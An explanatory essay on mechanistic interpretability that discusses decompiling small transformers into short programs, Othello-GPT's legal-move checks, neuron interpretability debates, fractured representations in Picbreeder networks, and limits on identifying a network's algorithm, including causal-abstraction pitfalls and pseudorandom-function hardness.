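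A person can sometimes work out what such a line does. One four-line program handles brackets nested up to four deep, and its MLP has no library equivalent. The team fed the MLP sample inputs and found that it allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are still open.

### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They started the training examples at random positions so that the networks would learn all the position codes needed for longer inputs. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as copying and sorting. The others used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, and the networks had to predict every symbol that could come next.

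| | Decompiled, if the best network generalised | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The team concludes that networks that generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs, and suggests that networks that don't generalise rely on more entangled mechanisms. This supports an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise on tasks that short RASP programs can solve.

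The successes are good evidence because the average agreement is 95%, on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. The programs also don't depend much on the pruning settings. For 17 of the 21 networks in one comparison, every sufficiently accurate run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published version.

The failures are much harder to interpret. In all five formal languages where a generalising network did not decompile, the obstacle was layer normalisation, although each network scored perfectly at every length tested. One of these languages is nested brackets up to three deep. Networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12 all decompiled into variants of the same program, so the network for depth 3 probably also follows a rule, but uses the normalisation in a way that the method cannot express. Another of the five languages has no program in a closely related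 version of RASP, according to earlier theory, so in that case there may be no program to recover.

The test is also harder for networks that do not generalise, because the program has to match the network's wrong answers on long inputs as well as its right ones. The team looked at six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at trained lengths but failed on longer inputs. When the team required agreement only at trained lengths, three of the six decompiled, so those three do follow a short program within the range they learned. The other three still did not decompile, and most of the networks that failed the normalisation test stayed dense under pruning even with the original normalisation in place, so the method's assumptions don't explain every failure.

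Networks that generalise do not always decompile, and vice versa. The team trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 decompiled, but the two sets differed. Three networks that copy lists in which no pair of neighbours repeats generalised without decompiling, and two networks for another task decompiled without generalising. The permutation trackers combined results in stages but failed on inputs slightly longer than those they were trained on, which is another reason not to treat poor generalisation as proof that a network has no algorithm.

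Binary addition was one of the three algorithmic failures, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles carries. The best network got only 50% of sums right at trained lengths and 1% at lengths from 51 to 100, so it contained no exact adder for the method to find.

A recovered program could pass the 90% threshold and still include rare checks that the network lacks. For example, the truncated 32-bit adder would easily pass, even though it lacks the terms for long carries. Some of the most readable versions are also less faithful. For one network that finds the majority bit in three interleaved strings, agreement fell from 92% to 80% when library operations replaced the learned parts.

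All these networks are small, with at most four layers, and each was trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training data is so varied. They find it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for individual tasks, and induction heads are an example.

### Tasks that come in one size

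Othello-GPT has no boards longer than those it was trained on to generalise to, and decompiling it this way would be difficult. Even for a network with eight layers and only four heads per layer, the full translation would be about 1.6 quadrillion lines long. A more basic problem is that the method explains attention better than MLPs. Most of the legal-move checks researchers have found are in MLP neurons, so hundreds of them could end up in a few lines marked as arbitrary functions.

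Researchers could test the program on other parts of the board instead of on longer inputs. They could write it from the neurons that serve the left half of the board, then use it to predict which checks they will find on the right. This tests the description without requiring the network to handle anything new. Withholding part of the board during training would be less informative because each neuron has its own weights. A network could learn every check on the left from a single template, and still nothing in training would lead it to develop those on the right.

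A second test is to use boards of other sizes. Networks for 6 × 6 Othello already exist, and researchers could train others for larger boards. If the legal-move program correctly predicts each network's checks when it is set to that network's board size, then all the sets of checks come from the same rule. This would show that training tends to find that rule at each size, but not that any one network can apply it at all sizes.

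Researchers could test the half of the network that tracks disc colours by varying game length. They could train the network on the first 40 moves of each game and test it on the rest, with random starting positions for the position codes as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A failure would be ambiguous because late boards differ from early ones in other ways, but accurate colours at move 60 would be strong evidence of a general update method.

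### Agreement between separately trained networks

If a network's checks are accidents of training, another network with a different random seed should have different ones. A shared rule should reappear, though perhaps in different components. Huang and colleagues' repeated runs allow this comparison. Of the ten networks per task, this is how many decompiled and how much they differed:

| Task | Decompiled | Distinct circuits | Distinct programs |
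|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated number | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is the clearest case. The ten networks have seven different circuits when compared component by component, but they all carry out the same three-line program. A program does not specify which head or layer carries out each step, so it can stay the same when the circuit changes.

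The program can change too, even within one training run. A network trained to copy lists without repeated pairs was almost perfectly accurate after 3,300 training steps. At that point it compared the current and the previous number separately and added the two scores. By the end of training it was no more accurate, but it had switched to using an MLP to encode three consecutive numbers jointly.

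In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for structure that trained networks share, without extracting a program. A "core" is a small set of directions in a network's activations. The network can perform its task using only these directions and fails without them. In the first experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, in which each state depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each had a three-dimensional core, and the cores matched with correlations of about 0.99 after a linear change of coordinates. The rule for moving from one step to the next within each core also had nearly the same eigenvalues as the process.

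This agreement may come more from the task than from a shared algorithm. When four probabilities must add up to 1, only three of them can vary freely, so we would expect any accurate predictor to need about three dimensions.

In Schiffman's second, more informative experiment, three networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. All three did it by rotation, like the dials in GPT-J, but they used different sets of dials. One dial is enough in principle, and 26 are possible. When training continued with a penalty on large weights, the networks added dials until they had nearly all 26, because spreading the computation over many dials keeps the total size of the weights down. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. A list of detectors would differ between the networks and get longer with training, even though the rule "add by rotating" stayed the same.

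Schiffman also compared six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping this direction in one model raised the probability of "are" from 6% to 75%. Sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. These correlations show that the models share a variable, but not that they compute it in the same way.

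Evidence for a shared step comes from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The models use one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second in each model, then used one model's map to predict how another model's second core responds to a change in its first. Maps taken from another model explained 60% of the response on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map and none when the alignment between models was shuffled.

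Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the activations resemble both equally, and 0 if they are always closer to those of its own variants.

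To test the score, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers made 100 network variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score distinguished the two kinds of algorithm when accuracy could not.

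On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. It does not contradict Schiffman's result, because none of the six models behind that result was a Pythia model, and two networks can share one step of a computation but differ in others.

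Agreement between networks is weaker evidence for an algorithm than a recovered program. Training on the same data favours the same heuristics, so two bags of heuristics could also look alike. Comparing two Othello networks trained with different random seeds would be more informative, because researchers know the full list of legal-move checks. If both networks lacked the same checks for long runs, this would suggest a rule that training had left incomplete in its rarest cases. If the missing checks were scattered and differed between the networks, the gaps would be accidents, and the checks they shared would be the better guide to the rule.

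## What can hide the structure or fake it

Every test so far depends on reading a network's checks correctly. A network can contain all of a rule's checks even when no single neuron shows them, and it can give perfect answers without any shared structure. Some methods also fit an algorithm to almost any network, even one that doesn't use it.

### Checks that no single neuron shows

Take three copies of one Othello template:

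- A: G1 is empty, F1 is opposing, E1 is own
- B: G2 is empty, F2 is opposing, E2 is own
- C: G3 is empty, F3 is opposing, E3 is own

Suppose one layer computes checks A, B and C, and three neurons in the next layer add them in pairs, giving n₁ = A + B, n₂ = B + C and n₃ = A + C.

| True checks | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

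Someone who looks only at the second layer will not find a neuron for any of the checks. Each neuron responds to two different squares, and each check appears in two neurons. But a change of basis, which describes the same activations with new coordinates, recovers all three:

A = (n₁ − n₂ + n₃) / 2

B = (n₁ + n₂ − n₃) / 2

C = (−n₁ + n₂ + n₃) / 2

The formulas correctly give 1, 0 and 1 for the last row of the table. The template is visible again in the new coordinates, with its copies one row apart. A linear probe trained to detect check A would learn the first formula.

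This is not superposition, because three neurons represent only three checks. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case as one of three ways in which neurons can look mixed without it. A fourth check, D, for the same pattern in row 4, could raise all three neurons by 1. The formulas for A, B and C would then each give ½ when only D is true, but a threshold of ¾ removes these false signals. The formula n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2 detects D, since it gives 1 when only D is true and 0 when only A, B or C is. But when only A and B are true, it gives 2, which falsely indicates D. With more checks than neurons, this method works only while few checks are true at once, which Hänni and colleagues also assumed in their proof.

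A check can also go undetected when a second neuron backs it up. Suppose a neuron e computes check A and a later neuron computes ReLU(A − e). While e works, the later neuron never fires, so switching it off changes nothing. Switching off e changes nothing either, because the later neuron then outputs A instead. Testing one component at a time therefore misses both, as it does with the inputs of an OR gate. Switching off both together, as Bushnaq and colleagues' method requires, would reveal the pair.

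### How mixed real neurons are

For several years, most interpretability researchers assumed that individual neurons in language models mix many unrelated features. They usually attributed this to superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

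In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread their evidence. In one famous example, a car detector in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit, now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, so it did not represent a hidden car. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

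The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how weak an activation must be for the auditors to ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be offshoots of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

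Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", so its effect on the output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

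A neuron in Othello-GPT might fire both for a line along row 1 and for another down column G. If both lines make G1 a legal move, the neuron serves a single function. This orderly part of the circuit would look arbitrary if we judged the neuron only by what activates it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports describing circuits in terms of neurons. It found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Schiffman found a single direction that controls the same choice, so what 100 neurons do together can have a much shorter description than a list of the neurons.

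In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. Computing with compressed features everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting that noise would probably take more resources than the compression saves. This argument is compatible with Hänni and colleagues' proof that such computation is possible, because the proof doesn't show that training produces it.

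The debate continues. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss (the error measure used in training) by only 2.9%. It also reports that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but some have mixed roles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models get larger, but the number rises about twentyfold, so even if every neuron is readable, researchers have many more to read at once in a larger model.

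The connections between neurons can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how two components that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights, because the residual stream they communicate through has too few dimensions to keep their signals apart. The strength of the connection suggests a role that it does not have. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. A program read straight from the weights could therefore contain checks that the network never performs, so researchers have to test each connection on real inputs.

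If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right, researchers can often read checks directly from neurons, so superposition is a weaker explanation for failing to find them. But a list of interpretable neurons doesn't by itself show that the circuit carries out one algorithm, since the entries in a telephone directory are simple too. Researchers still need a description that generates the list.

### The same picture from two different networks

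*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that produce the same output, although only one has an orderly internal structure. The example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. Visitors picked the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and wiring of the parents' networks.

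One of the evolved pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then started a second network with the same architecture from random weights and trained it to copy the skull pixel by pixel, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error. The two networks produce skulls that look identical.

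Since the inputs are the pixels of one picture, each neuron's activations also form a picture, which shows everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons shape the eyes, nose and mouth. It uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's patterns are irregular, and the left and right halves of its pictures do not match until the output layer.

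An evolved network can get symmetry from a single neuron that computes a bell-shaped function such as exp(−x²), where x is the distance to the right of the centre line. This function gives 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so later neurons that depend on x only through this value give the same output on both sides. The trained network instead draws each side separately and makes them match.

Changing one weight at a time shows the difference. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Most changes still leave a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any one weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any feature of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call its structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because information about one concept lies in disconnected pieces, and entangled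 because features that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is orderly in some other basis, as the three Othello checks above are. They tried the directions in which activations vary most and found no hidden order. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the basis. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still broke up.

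However, testing an unrolled program by changing single weights would give the wrong answer. If a legal-move circuit has one neuron for each of its 1,036 checks, changing a weight damages one check at one square and leaves its copies intact. The circuit would look fractured, although three short loops generate it. The experiment shows whether a network stores a rule once and reuses it, but a rule can also account for many parts that the network stores separately. A picture network can easily reuse its parts because it applies the same weights to every pixel. Othello-GPT doesn't share weights across the squares of its board in this way.

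The skull is also an unusual task because training covers every input the network will ever receive, so nothing penalises a patchwork that gets each pixel right. A shared rule is more useful to a network that has to handle new inputs.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3, released in 2020, used different mechanisms for the same sum when the objects changed, but their evidence is weak. The model correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A single mechanism that the wording disturbs could produce the same error. Later evidence from inside a model suggests that different tasks can share a mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses many of the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

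### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to the architecture in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights from scratch, many of its internal patterns became symmetric. They also took a trained, densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, then trained the network further after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric.

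Do and colleagues measured the effect by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero, so the improvement did not come from size alone. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer. These results suggest that redundant neurons can hide some order. But training continued between pruning rounds, so some of that order may have formed then rather than being there from the start. The score also depends on the vision-language model's judgement, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect.

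Two researchers from the skull study later helped to develop a training method that directly favours order, described in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. The first network is trained both to do its task and to be easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. With this addition, a network trained by gradient descent to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetric internal patterns.

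They also tested the method on division modulo 97, where the network has to answer questions it did not see in training. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but did not answer the held-out questions correctly until about step 79,000, a delay known as grokking. The added term cut the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the work of training the second network.

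The ordinary transformer is at least as informative about hidden rules. It was trained with only the common penalty on large weights and no added term, yet its neurons had developed highly regular patterns by the time it answered new questions. Standard training therefore doesn't always produce a fractured network. The skull shows that a perfect output is no evidence of shared structure, but not how often trained networks lack that structure.

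### When many explanations fit one network

Even when a network has an orderly structure, more than one explanation of it can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough that they could test nearly every possible explanation. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

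Researchers searched a network for circuits, meaning parts that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in all.

Some of this freedom comes from choosing the threshold above which a neuron counts as "on". If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂, its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. An observer who sets the threshold at 0.5 will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets it at 1.5 will call it an AND gate, and both descriptions fit all four inputs.

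Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways in total. A fit required the neurons to respond correctly to interventions as well as to ordinary inputs, so causal experiments alone did not identify a single explanation.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

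These counts overstate how hard it is to tell whether a network follows one rule. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference matters for editing the network, but the rule is the same in both. XOR's truth table also has only four rows, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. An account of Othello-GPT has to fit hundreds of checks across thousands of positions, so it is less likely to fit by coincidence. Nobody has measured how much less likely, and Othello-GPT is also far larger than these networks.

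### Mappings that do the work themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of freedom, in how researchers translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. It studies causal abstraction, a framework that treats a network as carrying out an algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm.

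The standard experiment is a form of activation patching. Suppose researchers think a 4-bit adding network stores the carry c₃ in some part of a layer. This carry is 1 in 7 + 1 and 0 in 1 + 1. They run the network on 1 + 1 but replace that part of the layer with its value from 7 + 1. If they are right, the answer should change from 2 to 10, because the sum gains a carry worth 8. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

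A variable rarely has its own neurons, so researchers first transform the layer's activations, make the swap in the new coordinates, and transform the result back. The change of basis for the three Othello checks is a linear transformation of this kind. The definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear ones, provided they can be reversed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

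- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The result depends mainly on the second condition. If every input produces different activations, a complex enough transformation can identify the input, compute c₃ itself, and choose new activations that lead to the predicted answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. A lookup table that adds correctly and meets the conditions would therefore pass as a ripple-carry adder, a lookahead adder, or any other design that fits into its layers.

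Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear transformation, the algorithm fitted models with random weights almost perfectly. It also fitted partly trained versions of the largest model tested, long before that model learned the task at around step 3,000.

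Limiting the transformation to linear maps helps only partly. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the transformation may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

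Limiting the analysis to linear methods seems reasonable for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had shown by 2025 that a pretrained language model uses a variable that it stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The Othello-GPT results also support starting with linear methods. Reading the board from the model seemed to require non-linear probes until Nanda and colleagues found the right labels for the discs, and then linear probes worked.

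Testing the transformation on unfamiliar inputs also helps. When the test sentences contained names absent from the transformation's training data, the fit collapsed, as expected if the transformation had memorised names. Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network, as Saparov and colleagues did in their path-finding work. If the algorithm fits there too, the fit is not evidence about what training produced. The explanation's description length should also include the length of the transformation, so a transformation containing a lookup table would lose most of the advantage of a short program.

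### Rules that no efficient test can detect

Better controls cannot make every rule visible. In 1997, the cryptographers Moni Naor and Omer Reingold described a family of functions with a short formula and outputs that look random. The secret key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. For an input with bits x₁ to xₙ, multiply a₀ by every aᵢ whose bit is 1, raise a fixed number g to that power, and keep the remainder after division by a prime p:

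f(x) = g^(a₀ × the product of all aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) mod p

A toy version with g = 2, p = 23 and the key 3, 5, 7, 4 gives:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 4 |

For the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, and 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by p. In a secure version, p has hundreds of digits, and a key of 129 numbers determines the outputs for all 2¹²⁸ inputs of 128 bits.

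Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute these functions because they can multiply many numbers together and take remainders in a fixed number of layers. To raise g to a power, such a circuit multiplies stored values of g, g², g⁴ and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal used this kind of circuit to describe transformers.

Their security rests on the standard decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that someone who knows g and sees gᵃ and gᵇ (both modulo p) has no efficient way to tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. If this holds, no efficient test can distinguish such a function from one with truly random outputs, even if the tester chooses the inputs. The assumption applies only to ordinary computers, because a large quantum computer could break it.

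This rules out any efficient behavioural test that detects every short rule. Looking inside the network may help, because the key could be visible in the weights. But a similar problem can remain even after researchers have read every check correctly. Someone could use a function of this kind to pick 1,036 four-square conditions for an Othello board. The formula and key would take under 10,000 bits, compared with about 31,000 for the list, yet the conditions would look unrelated to anyone without the key. So failing to find a description that generates the list doesn't rule out one that is short and runs quickly.

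Finding circuits can also be computationally hard. *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses how the difficulty grows with the size of the network. Finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole on a particular input is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Finding a part that works for all inputs is harder still, and many versions of these problems remain hard when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest goals are feasible. For example, an efficient method can find a working part that contains at least one indispensable neuron, though the part may be much larger than necessary.

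### Why trained networks may be easier

Hardness results of this kind describe the worst networks of each size. To prove them, theorists typically translate a hard logic problem into a network's weights, so that finding the circuit would solve the problem. Training does not choose weights that way. The general logic problem is NP-hard, but engineers routinely solve large cases from chip design because those cases have structure that their software can use.

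Researchers can recognise a rule without finding the smallest circuit. Huang and colleagues' decompiler does not guarantee the shortest program, but it reduced 16 million lines to three. A circuit with a few unnecessary neurons can still show the same template at many squares.

A stronger argument applies to the pseudorandom functions. If gradient descent could learn such a function from examples well enough to predict its outputs on new inputs, then training a network and checking its predictions would efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, which the Diffie–Hellman assumption rules out. Ordinary training on inputs and outputs can therefore memorise examples of the function but cannot discover the rule. A network that generalises must have learned something that leaves detectable traces in its behaviour.

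This argument does not rule out every way a rule could be hard to see. An engineer could write a pseudorandom function into a network's weights by hand. Training could also arrange the parts of a learnable rule in a confusing way, because the argument covers only what the network computes, not how. No theorem guarantees that trained networks are easy to read, and the decompiler failed on some networks that generalised perfectly.
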